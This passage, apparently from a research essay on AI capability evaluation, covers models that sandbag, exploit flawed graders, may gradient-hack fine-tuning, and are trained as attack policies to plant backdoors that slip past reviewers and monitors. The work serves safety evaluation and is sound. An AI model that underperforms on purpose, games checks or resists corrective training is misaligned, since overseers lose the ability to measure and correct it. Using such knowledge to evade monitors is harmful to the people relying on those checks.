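Researchers at AISI, FAR.AI and Anthropic ran the closest thing to a replication on a larger model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which a red team prepared five models and a second team had to work out which ones were underperforming. Two were, both versions of Llama-3.3-70B, which is about ten times the size of the strong models in the 2024 study. One, nicknamed Cedar, underperformed on a wide range of tests, and the other, Oak, only on a set of cybersecurity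 challenges.

A single correct example, which came from the stronger model Claude Opus, was enough to recover the full hidden skill on the same test in both cases. Cedar even did better after this training than it did with its password. (The second team ran out of time to try this on Oak during the game, so that result comes from a later analysis.)

Training on a single example did not always improve scores on other tests. Training Cedar on one hard science question also raised its score on the cybersecurity challenges by 17 percentage points. Oak improved by 7 points on a set of reasoning problems after training on one of them, but its cybersecurity score did not change. Oak's result is much less encouraging than the transfer in the 2024 study. The models in that study, like Cedar, were probably holding back in every area the researchers tested, so an example from one area could weaken a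 habit that affected them all. Oak was not holding back on the reasoning problems, so an example of good reasoning did not change its behavior on cybersecurity.

An evaluator of attack skills should expect something closer to Oak. A model that holds back only when asked for a backdoor already performs at full ability on ordinary programming, so training it on ordinary programming examples would correct nothing. Helpful-only training, which teaches a model not to refuse, may not help either. When Taylor and colleagues' second team tried it, no model improved, and most scores fell. Earlier researchers had used it successfully on locked models, but often with training data much closer to the tests.

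The training also raised some scores by more than removing a lock could explain. Oak gained 35 points on the cybersecurity challenges, although its password added only 13, and a model with no hidden abilities gained 10 points on hard science questions. The example may have taught the models a better approach or a clearer format for their answers. These extra gains make it hard to tell which models had hidden abilities, but they are less of a problem for an evaluator who only wants to know how well a model can perform.

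The second team could use up to 16 examples per test, a limit meant to represent the few that people might write by hand. But a more capable model wrote the examples, and the tests had clear right answers. A company testing its most capable model for covert attacks would have neither advantage. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hold back because of their own goals.

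### When a model reasons before it answers

People rarely have time to write out the long reasoning that many current models produce, so an evaluator might supply only the answers and let the model write its own reasoning. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning* (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning) reports a test of this on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters. The researchers instructed the model to fail on difficult mathematics problems, then trained it on another model's answers to different tasks.

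The model's reasoning often did not match the other model's answers. On one programming problem, for example, the model planned in its reasoning to start by computing a list of prime numbers, but the other model's answer never did so. Training on such pairs made the model worse at mathematics even when instructed to do its best. The damage almost disappeared when the researchers removed the mismatched pairs, and it grew when they had the model reason at greater length.

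Leaving the reasoning blank during training avoided this conflict, and the model then did much better on the problems it had been told to fail. It improved because the training had made it worse at following instructions in general, including the instruction to fail. Training it to ignore requests for pirate-style comments in its code worked as well as training it to ignore requests to do badly. This effect would not help with a model that held back for its own reasons, without being instructed to.

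Even training on correct examples of the task can harm a model. *Supervised fine-tuning as a method for training-based AI* reports that 10 to 100 such examples almost stopped the same model's deliberate errors in mathematics, but its score recovered to only 50% to 90% of normal because the training had reduced its ability.

A low score after training has at least three possible explanations. The model may lack the skill, it may still be holding back, or the training may have damaged the model. An evaluator can check for damage by testing the model on similar harmless tasks before and after training. This would catch a general loss of ability, but perhaps not a loss of only the attack skill.

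### Text that the model did not write

Imitation could also fail if the model can tell that someone else wrote the examples. Shlegeris and Stastny suggest that it might notice the examples are far below its own standard, or be able to recognise which text is its own. Backdoors written by people could easily be both worse than the model's own code and recognisable as someone else's.

A model that recognises the text could still learn to imitate it, but it might learn to perform well only where such text appears and continue to hold back everywhere else. The evaluator would then see good results during training and a poor result on the real test, and might conclude that the model had reached its limit.

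This would be difficult for the model. It has no memory of earlier training examples, so it would have to predict what the examples look like and match their quality there while avoiding good performance elsewhere. It would have to do this consistently, in the single pass of computation that produces each word. Shlegeris and Stastny give arguments on both sides and report no experiment, so it is best to treat this as a possibility to guard against. Writing the examples in the model's own style, as far as possible, would reduce the risk.

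A model might go further and choose its outputs so that training changes it in ways that suit its goals, which is called gradient hacking. (A gradient determines how training adjusts each parameter.) In a crude version that Shlegeris and Stastny find plausible, the model considers, as it processes each example, whether the evaluators are likely to train on inputs like this one. Fine-tuning might then strengthen this way of deciding when to perform well, rather than a general habit of performing well.

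The online post *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* argues that gradient hacking would be hard for current models. Its evidence comes from attempts to make models tamper-resistant, so that later training cannot easily remove their safety features. One such method searches for parameters that will withstand fine-tuning, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning consistently undo its effect. The developers of these defences can change the model's parameters and control its training, whereas a gradient hacker can influence only its own outputs and internal activity. If developers can't make a model resist fine-tuning with those advantages, a model of roughly human ability should find it even harder.

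The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how good the existing defences are, and the post concedes that future ones may be better. Developers also usually add these defences after the main training, while a model with its own goals might begin to shape itself earlier. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works before that point and produces more lasting resistance. According to the post, filtering probably could not produce a model that schemes, so it does not count against the post's conclusion.

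Commenters on the post disagreed about the theory. One argued that supervised fine-tuning should be able to reverse almost anything, because the model cannot choose which examples it sees, and the right examples can undo whatever earlier ones taught. Another replied that training may be more like cooling a material into a crystal, which can settle into a form that is hard to leave. The first commenter also pointed out that training away a response that appears only after a particular trigger may be impractical if nobody knows the trigger. The password-locked models do not disprove this, because they performed badly whenever the password was missing, so ordinary training examples could correct the bad behaviour directly. Ordinary examples would not correct a response that appears only after a rare trigger, because they would not bring it out.

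The post covers only what it calls the best case, in which the evaluator has a set of questions with correct answers, trains the model on some and tests it on others of the same kind. A company testing for backdoors rarely has such a set.

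## Can reinforcement learning with automatic checks replace examples?

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do. Suppose nobody on an evaluation team can hack a particular computer, which shows a blue banana on its screen only if someone has hacked it. The team can't demonstrate an attack, but they can tell whether one has worked by looking at the screen. If an AI model can hack the computer but holds back, can the team train it to make the banana appear?

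Reinforcement learning with automatic checks can probably replace examples, according to the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis, which safety researchers have debated since 2023. The hypothesis is that if a model can do a task, and people can check whether it has done it, then existing training methods can almost always get the model to do it. It does not cover wildly superhuman models. If it is true, evaluators could measure attack skills that nobody can demonstrate.

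The main argument for the hypothesis is that the model already has the knowledge, so training only has to bring it out, and the check identifies which attempts to strengthen. The main argument against it is that all of the model's attempts might fail. Training would then have nothing to strengthen, and a team that can't hack the computer couldn't supply a successful attempt itself.

Even if the hypothesis holds for 99 attack skills out of 100, the exception is a problem for an evaluator who can't tell in advance which skill it is. Exceptions matter less to a developer who only wants useful work from a model, such as finding security flaws, because the check confirms when the work is done.

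### What counts as being capable

The hypothesis is hard to test until someone defines "capable". Researchers often treat a model as capable of a task if a little fine-tuning gets it to do that task. That makes the hypothesis almost true by definition, because a model counts as capable only if training can bring out the skill.

In practice, it can also be unclear whether a model was capable all along. One team might spend $1,000 on fine-tuning, see a 50% success rate and declare the model incapable, while another spends $1 million and reaches 95%. Or the model might succeed only after an expert reads its failed attempts and adds advice to the prompt.

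One way to repair the hypothesis is to define its two halves separately. A model is capable of a task if it would do the task after fine-tuning on, say, 1,000 good demonstrations, even if nobody can write them. An evaluator can get the model to do the task if training without those demonstrations succeeds within a large budget, perhaps 1% of the model's original training cost. The hypothesis then makes the substantive claim that a check and a lot of computing power can make up for missing demonstrations.

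If a model has its own goals, "can do a task" could also mean that the model would do the task whenever doing so served those goals. This definition is closer to what the software company fears, but it is harder to test.

The budget is a problem if there are many skills to test. For a model that cost $100 million to train, 1% is $1 million, so testing 1,000 separate skills would cost $1 billion, ten times as much as training the model. An evaluator could instead train on ten skills and hope that the model stops holding back on the others. But this may not work, since training Oak, the model that underperformed only on cybersecurity, on a reasoning problem did not change its cybersecurity score.

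### One step of training

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common reinforcement learning method for language models. If the software company used it to train an attack policy, one step would go as follows.

1. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, say 64 programs that each do their job and contain a backdoor.
2. An automatic check gives a reward of 1 to each attempt that succeeds and 0 to each that fails. (Assume for now that the check is reliable.)
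3. The training software works out the advantage of each attempt, which is a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group.
4. The software adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one become less likely. A larger advantage has a stronger effect.

The formula for the advantage is

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

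If one attempt in 64 succeeds, the mean reward is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the standard deviation is about 0.124. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.016) / 0.124, or about 7.9, while each failure has an advantage of about −0.13. If half the attempts had succeeded, each success would have an advantage of only 1. A single lucky attempt therefore gets a large weight in training, and nobody on the red team needs to have thought of the attack beforehand.

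If no attempt succeeds, every reward is 0 and so is the mean. As Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, every advantage is then 0 too. The group therefore has no effect on what the model learns from rewards. The same happens if all 64 attempts succeed. (In practice, the software adds a tiny number to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero.)

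A lack of variety can have the same result. *Exploration Hacking* notes that a model that always produces the same attempt will always get the same reward, so it learns nothing from the group. Developers therefore make the model's choices more random during training or give it a small bonus for variety.

### How rare is too rare?

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, a group of 64 attempts has a 1 − (1 − *p*)^64 chance of containing at least one success. The table shows this chance for several values of *p*, along with the chance of at least one success in 1,000 groups, or 64,000 attempts, if the model does not improve along the way.

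| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 64 attempts | At least one success in 64,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.006% | 6.2% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.000006% | 0.006% |

Reinforcement learning can readily elicit a skill that appears once in 1,000 attempts. The model learns nothing from most groups of attempts, but about one group in 16 contains a success, and each success makes later ones more likely. If the skill appears once in a billion attempts, the red team would almost certainly see no success in 64,000 attempts, and would need about 690 million for an even chance of seeing one.

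The check works equally well in every row of the table, but the rows differ in exploration, the variety of attempts the model makes. Whether the hypothesis holds for a given skill therefore depends heavily on how often the model shows that skill at the start of training. The password-locked models fit this pattern, since training with rewards recovered their hidden skills only when their first answers were good enough.

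The red team has some influence over the starting rate. A model that almost never plants a backdoor in ordinary work may do so often when asked, so a good prompt before training could move a skill several rows up the table. Prompting helps less if the team cannot describe the strategy it is looking for, or if the model deliberately holds back its best attempts.

### Doing better than the examples

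When successes do occur, this kind of training is not limited by anyone's demonstrations. The best-known evidence comes from Go. The original AlphaGo learned from games between strong human players before it practised against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used no human games. It started with random moves, played against itself and learned from who won. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

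DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried something similar with a language model in 2025. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a model that had only learned to predict text, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Many other groups then copied the approach.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from one such experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. Rewarding correct answers raised its score on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems from 34.5% to 76.3%. Some of that gain may come from presenting answers in the form the check accepts, rather than from better mathematics.

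These results make it plausible that a model could discover attacks its red team would never have written. But Go is a favourable case. Yue and colleagues point out that a language model has vastly more possible outputs than a Go player has moves, so a model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. The model has to start from what it learned in its original training, which makes success possible but keeps most of its attempts close to what it would have written anyway.

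Self-play also guarantees successes to learn from, because one side wins every game of Go. A beginner playing another beginner wins about half the time. But a good monitor might catch all 64 attempts in every group, leaving the model no successes to learn from.

### New skills or more reliable ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives language models new skills or makes them use existing ones more reliably. Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* attempts is correct. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

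pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

The measure mainly reflects reliability when the model gets one attempt, and comes closer to showing what the model can do at all when it gets hundreds. If training had taught new skills, the trained model should still outperform the original when both get hundreds of attempts.

In most of the experiments it was not. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's results on 821 mathematics problems kept out of the training data.

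| Training steps | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The trained model was nearly three times as likely to succeed on one attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer problems than the original. Yue and colleagues found similar patterns in programming and in problems with images. With enough attempts at the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 and the trained model solved 19, all of which the original also solved.

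With so many attempts, the original model might have got some answers right by luck. The researchers read its reasoning for 25 problems that it rarely solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. Programming problems are also hard to solve by guessing, because the code has to pass every test. But the decline did not occur with all six training algorithms that the researchers compared. Three matched or slightly outperformed the original model at 256 attempts.

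*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the decline under which reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) could still teach new skills. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256. Further training on that problem can barely raise pass@256, but it makes the model's answers less varied, so the model can lose solutions to other problems.

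In their experiment on a mathematics model of similar size, most of the benefit came in the first five passes through the training problems. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, the average score with one attempt on two tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The model learned to solve some problems it had previously failed in all 256 attempts, but lost the ability to solve a larger number.

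A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it, since a model that succeeds once in 500 attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time. So some of the apparently new skills may have been rare ones that the model already had. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and pass@256 rose above the original model's level on the harder tests, which suggests that the improvement was not just luck.

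Their method also shows that failures can be useful. It gives each failed attempt a reward of −1 without comparing it with the rest of the group, so training makes the model less likely to repeat what it tried. This probably works best when the model is already close to succeeding. A model that succeeds 2% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row about 85% of the time, so the model may have been able to solve many of the test problems with more attempts. If only one attempt in a billion would work, penalizing 64 failures gives the model almost no information about what to try instead.

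A theoretical argument supports the more pessimistic side. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, treats a model as choosing among a fixed set of strategies, each of which works on some problems. Training changes how often the model uses each one:

new share ∝ old share × e^(*τf*)

Here *f* is the strategy's average success rate over all problems, and *τ* measures how long training has run. The shares add up to 1, so one strategy's share can grow only if another's shrinks. If each strategy is the only one that works on certain problems, any improvement in the average must make the model worse at some problem.

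For example, suppose a model uses two strategies equally often. Strategy A solves 60% of problems, strategy B solves a different 10%, and neither solves the rest. With one attempt, the model succeeds 35% of the time on average, and with 256 attempts it solves nearly all of the 70%. After training with *τ* = 20, it uses strategy B only about once in 22,000 attempts. Its success rate on one attempt rises to 60%, but with 256 attempts it solves only slightly more than 60% of the problems.

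The theorem assumes too much to settle the dispute, although Liu claims that it does. The model in the theorem begins with every strategy it will ever have and never gets better at using any of them. Under those assumptions, training can only change how often the model uses each strategy, and the two sides disagree about whether real training does more. Even within the theorem, if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem, switching to it does not hurt the model's performance on any problem. The theorem is most useful as a warning that training for a good average can make a model abandon a strategy that works only in special cases.

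Other recent results are mixed. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed the answers a model gave but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports one of the clearest results in the other direction. The model's task was to write program specifications, which are precise descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model solved 96.3% of the problems and its starting model solved 85.7%. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and the reverse happened only once.

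The gap in *AuXSpec* was still closing, from 13.0 percentage points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, so part of it may again reflect rare skills. The starting model had also already undergone supervised fine-tuning. The result is therefore good evidence that rewards can add to what examples achieve, but weaker evidence that rewards can replace examples.

Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training builds new abilities by making a model better at smaller tasks it can already solve. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right 20% of the time. It will complete the whole task about once in 10 million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 90%, it will complete the task about 35% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at each step, but someone who tested it on the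 whole task would say it had learned to do something new.

This also explains how both sides could be right about their own experiments. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the dispute unresolved and suggests that the outcome depends on how close the model already is to solving the task. Training makes a model more reliable at what it can already do, and may produce new behaviour at the limit of its ability. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites theoretical work showing that, in many cases, reinforcement learning needs a starting model that already produces good answers reasonably often. Longer training may extend that limit, as Cai and colleagues note from earlier research, but the model must first produce some output that earns a reward.

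### A few examples to start with

Cai and colleagues tested whether a small number of examples could provide that beginning. They gave each of five models 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts the first success took. For each model, they chose ten problems that had taken it many attempts and ten that it had never solved. They fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to these 20 problems, then trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times, using about 60 examples per model.

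Reinforcement learning alone lowered the models' average pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning with the added examples raised it by 9.8 points. This is a large difference for so few examples, but they may not account for all of it, because the method also used more carefully chosen problems for reinforcement learning.

For an evaluator, this suggests that rewards can replace most examples but perhaps not all of them. The examples also limit the model's quality less than they do in supervised fine-tuning alone, because the model can improve on them. But Cai and colleagues had a teacher model that could solve mathematics problems, and a red team may have no such teacher for attacks. At the earlier figure of 40 hours per example with full reasoning, 60 examples would take a person more than a year of work.

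### Why both answers matter to an evaluator

Even if training only makes existing skills more reliable, it achieves much of what an evaluator wants. If a model can plant a backdoor only once in 100 attempts, its results are a poor guide to its best performance until training makes it succeed nearly every time. But training could reinforce the wrong skill.

Suppose the coding model has two ways of planting backdoors. The crude way goes unnoticed 30% of the time. The subtle way goes unnoticed 90% of the time, but the model uses it only once in 10,000 attempts. In a group of 64 attempts, about 19 crude ones succeed, and more than 99% of groups contain no subtle attempt, so training strengthens the crude method. Under Liu's formula, the subtle method would eventually dominate because its success rate is higher, but the formula averages over unlimited attempts. In a real training run, the model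 might stop using the subtle method before ever being rewarded for it.

The red team would see the score level off at 30% and might take this for the model's limit. It would then estimate a 2.7% chance of success for the attack that needs three unnoticed actions, when the subtle method would succeed 73% of the time.

The team can reduce this danger by making larger groups of attempts, repeating the training with different prompts, and keeping the original model's best attempts for comparison. When Yue and colleagues raised the group size from 8 to 32 attempts per problem, the trained model solved slightly more problems at high *k*, but the original still overtook it.

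If training teaches new skills, the evaluator may instead overestimate the model, because a high score may reflect thousands of rounds of practice against the monitor. The high score is still the right one to use if outsiders could obtain the model and train it themselves. But if the company is worried only about what the model might do on its own, it needs to know how much of the skill the model had before this training.

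Comparing the model before and after training partly shows whether the training taught a new skill. If the original model succeeded in one attempt out of 200, the training probably made an existing skill more reliable. If the original model failed 10,000 times and the trained model succeeds regularly, the training may have taught the skill, or the original model may have been holding back.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

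Before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, it used reinforcement learning to estimate the model's worst-case risks. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and train it further. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity, assuming that a well-equipped attacker might do the same. This attacker would have technical expertise, a training budget of at least $1 million in computing time, and the ability to collect specialised data, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

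They began by rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. For cybersecurity, they then trained it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system or solves a similar puzzle to find a hidden piece of text, called the "flag". The flag makes the task easy to check automatically. The model worked in a terminal with standard security tools and could browse the web, but the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

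The researchers kept the hardest challenges, written for professionals, for the final test. They also tested the model in five simulated networks, where it had to chain several steps to complete an attack.

The training achieved little in cybersecurity. The model's score on the professional challenges rose slightly, but chance could explain the increase. The model still scored below o3, then one of OpenAI's most capable released models, on every cybersecurity test. In the simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Biology scores improved substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it had learned more or made better use of the web.

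Wallace and colleagues also tried imitation, fine-tuning gpt-oss on successful attempts by a forerunner of o3. In another version, they first had gpt-oss put those attempts into its own words. Neither version helped, and letting the model choose among several possible next steps added only a few percentage points. A shortage of good examples therefore does not fully explain the failures they saw, most of which involved general skills such as managing time and using tools, on which the model had already had extensive training.

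More attempts would have raised the score, but slowly. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They note that this might be practical for someone searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter an attacker who needed to avoid detection on a live system. Even if each failed attempt had a 1% chance of alerting someone, there would be only about a 2.5% chance that 366 failures all went unnoticed. A skill that appears only at a high *k* is therefore much less useful for a covert attack than for a mathematics test.

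According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that, even after this training, the model did not reach OpenAI's "High" capability level in either area. The results contributed to the decision to release the model. *Exploration Hacking* states that leading AI companies use reinforcement learning this way before releasing new models, but cites only this study as an example.

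The study is stronger evidence than a test of the released model would have been, because OpenAI used its own best training methods and a large budget. Wallace and colleagues still list several reasons they may not have reached the model's maximum ability. Their training set was small, at 264 challenges, and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The supporting software was also simple. The flat score after training therefore does not rule out skills that those challenges did not elicit.

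The study also examined only what outsiders could do with the model. It did not test for a model holding back for its own reasons. The reward was for finding the flag, so training did not favour attacks that a defender would miss.

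## Can an automatic check tell whether an attack would go unnoticed?

OpenAI's worst-case test rewarded a model for finding a hidden piece of text, which a computer can check exactly. The software company can usually run a program to check whether it does its job and whether its backdoor works, but whether anyone would notice the backdoor depends on who is looking.

In steganography, too, a computer can check whether the hidden message got through by comparing what the receiver recovered with what the sender hid, but this comparison can't show whether the text looked ordinary. If the message is 20 random bits, a receiver who guessed would match it only about once in a million tries.

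An evaluator can only measure how often an attack goes unnoticed by particular reviewers under particular conditions. Suppose ten engineers review a program that contains a backdoor, and three of them spot it. The other 70% missed it, given the time they had and what they knew. Ten security specialists might miss it only 20% of the time, and so might the same engineers if they were warned that some of the programs contain backdoors.

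Cachin's definition of steganography gives, in principle, an exact measure of how detectable hidden messages are, the relative entropy between ordinary texts and texts with a hidden message. Nobody can calculate it for real writing, because that would require the probability of every possible text. A monitor's results only put a lower limit on it. If the monitor flags texts with hidden messages no more often than ordinary texts, that limit is zero, which could mean that the messages are well hidden or that the monitor is poor.

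### Why people cannot score every attempt

Training produces too many programs for a careful human reader to judge them all. A run with 1,000 groups of 64 attempts yields 64,000 programs. At ten minutes each, one person would need more than 10,000 hours to read them, or about five years of full-time work, and the results would reflect only that person's judgment.

People can still grade a finished attack policy. If reviewers miss 90 backdoors in a random sample of 100, the true miss rate for reviewers like them is probably between about 83% and 94%. Reviewing the sample takes about 17 hours, plus time to read some harmless programs, which the company should mix in so that reviewers don't expect a backdoor every time. Human grades are riskier as a training signal. Clymer warns in an essay for Redwood Research that if people can't recognise a model's best work, training may teach the model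 to exploit their errors.

So the red team will probably use an automatic judge for most of the training. To assess how well that works, it helps to know first how often automatic checks are wrong about ordinary code, where nobody is trying to hide anything.

### Errors in ordinary code checks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects that AI companies have widely used to measure coding ability. A model has to fix a reported issue in the code, and it succeeds if its fix passes tests that it can't see. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to choose the 500, so the set was supposed to be free of faulty problems.

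OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem and found serious flaws in at least 59.4%. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function name the problem didn't mention. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. The rate in the full set is probably lower, because OpenAI picked problems that models often failed, but the flawed ones it found make up about 16% of the 500.

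OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, then audited that too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the set's 731 public tasks were broken. A review with AI agents had found 200 broken tasks, and a review by engineers had found 249. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which revises the set, describes a separate automated audit that sent 387 tasks to engineers for revision.

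Tasks that developers use for training have similar problems. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports an audit of 2,265 such tasks by two AI models. For each suspected flaw, the models had to write an alternative fix and show that the tests rejected it. They flagged 1,091 tasks (48%) as having tests that would reject a correct solution.

Most of these errors make a model look less capable than it is. They would be especially damaging for a red team, because overly strict tests tend to reject unusual solutions. If the red team's check accepts only the kinds of backdoor the team had in mind, a model that invents a better kind will get no reward for it.

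Tests can also be too lenient. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified and found that about one in five passing solutions from the 30 best systems were wrong. The top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. But stronger tests can also reject correct solutions. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that the SWE-ABS researchers first had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because those tests depended on details of the reference solution. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) reports that deliberate attempts to pass without solving the problem also succeed fairly often.

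### What counts as a success

Even with good tests, someone has to decide which ways of passing them count. When METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same way.

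| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model and its attempts are the same in all three rows. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

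A red team has an even harder decision to make, because breaking rules is part of what it wants to measure. If the attack policy succeeds through a bug that exists only in the test copy of the company's system, the red team learns little about the real product. But if the real product has the bug too, the red team has found something important. An automatic check based only on the outcome would score both cases the same.

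### A check that is wrong 1% of the time

A check's errors matter most when success is rare. Suppose that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, and that the check passes every success but also 1% of failures. Out of 100,000 attempts, 100 succeed and 99,900 fail. The check passes the 100 successes and 999 of the failures, so about 91% of the attempts it rewards are failures.

The same check does much better when successes are more common.

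| Attempts that truly succeed | True successes rewarded | Failures rewarded | Share of rewards that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 999 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 900 | 8% |
| 1 in 2 | 50,000 | 500 | 1% |

A check that looks reliable on problems the model often solves may therefore be nearly useless for counting rare successes. In the top row, the red team would report a success rate of 1.1% when the true rate is 0.1%.

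This doesn't mean that training would fail. If the mistakes are random, a true success is still 100 times as likely to earn a reward as a failure is, and no particular way of failing does better than any other. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, show this with a simple formula. If *a* is the chance that the check passes a failure and *b* is the chance that it rejects a success, then

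expected reward = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × true reward

Here the true reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. In the example, *a* is 0.01 and *b* is 0, so a success earns 1 on average and a failure earns 0.01. Random errors shrink this difference, but successes still earn more on average than failures as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the same condition from a model of how training spreads successful strategies, and predicts that training makes performance worse if the sum is more than 1.

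But the outcome changes if the check always makes the same mistake. Suppose the 999 wrongly passed failures are all of one kind, and the check passes that kind every time. The model then has two strategies that always earn a reward, one that works, which it uses in 0.1% of attempts, and one that fails, which it uses in about 1%. Under Liu's formula, a strategy's share grows with how often it is rewarded, so both grow equally fast and the failing one stays about ten times as common. By the end of training, the check would pass every attempt, but only about 9% would truly succeed.

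### Random mistakes and repeatable ones

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference by adding errors to a check for arithmetic problems. They also had the right answers, so they could track the models' true scores during training. When the check made random mistakes, even fairly often, the models learned more slowly but ended up at a similar level. The same was true when the check rejected correct answers in one format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

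The check did more harm when it wrongly passed a recognisable kind of answer. In one version, it passed any answer that was close enough to the right one. Within about 50 training steps it was passing almost every wrong answer, so the models had little left to learn from and stopped improving. In another version, it passed any answer containing a certain word. The true score levelled off early when the word was "Certainly", but fell almost to zero when it was "python", because the models began to write something like computer code and then made up its output.

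Both checks had the same kind of flaw, but only one of the words encouraged a bad way of doing arithmetic. The collapse could happen even when the check passed very few wrong answers at the start. So a red team could test its check on the model's first thousand attempts, find few mistakes, and still end up with an attack policy that depends on those mistakes.

Accidental mistakes in a check may be less dangerous than planted ones. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on the same problems, some with the original tests (about three per problem) and others with a stricter set (about 105 per problem). In the main experiment, the original tests made the model's training reward 8.37 percentage points too high, and about half of the programs they wrongly passed had real bugs. But the two groups of models scored within a fraction of a point of each other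 on new problems, and the share of wrongly passed programs did not grow during training. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, so larger models, or models trained for longer, might exploit the same gaps.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, concludes that the kind of mistake a check makes matters more than how often the mistake occurs. Whether the model can discover and reproduce the mistake matters most. Gupta and Joshi caution that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, mostly on mathematics, and that nobody had yet studied how faulty checks affect training on long tasks for AI agents. Planting a backdoor in a large product is more like those long tasks than like mathematics problems.

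### Training against a judge

The red team would probably use another AI model to judge whether an attack looks innocent. Researchers were studying what happens when a model trains against an imperfect judge before this kind of reinforcement learning became common. They often cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

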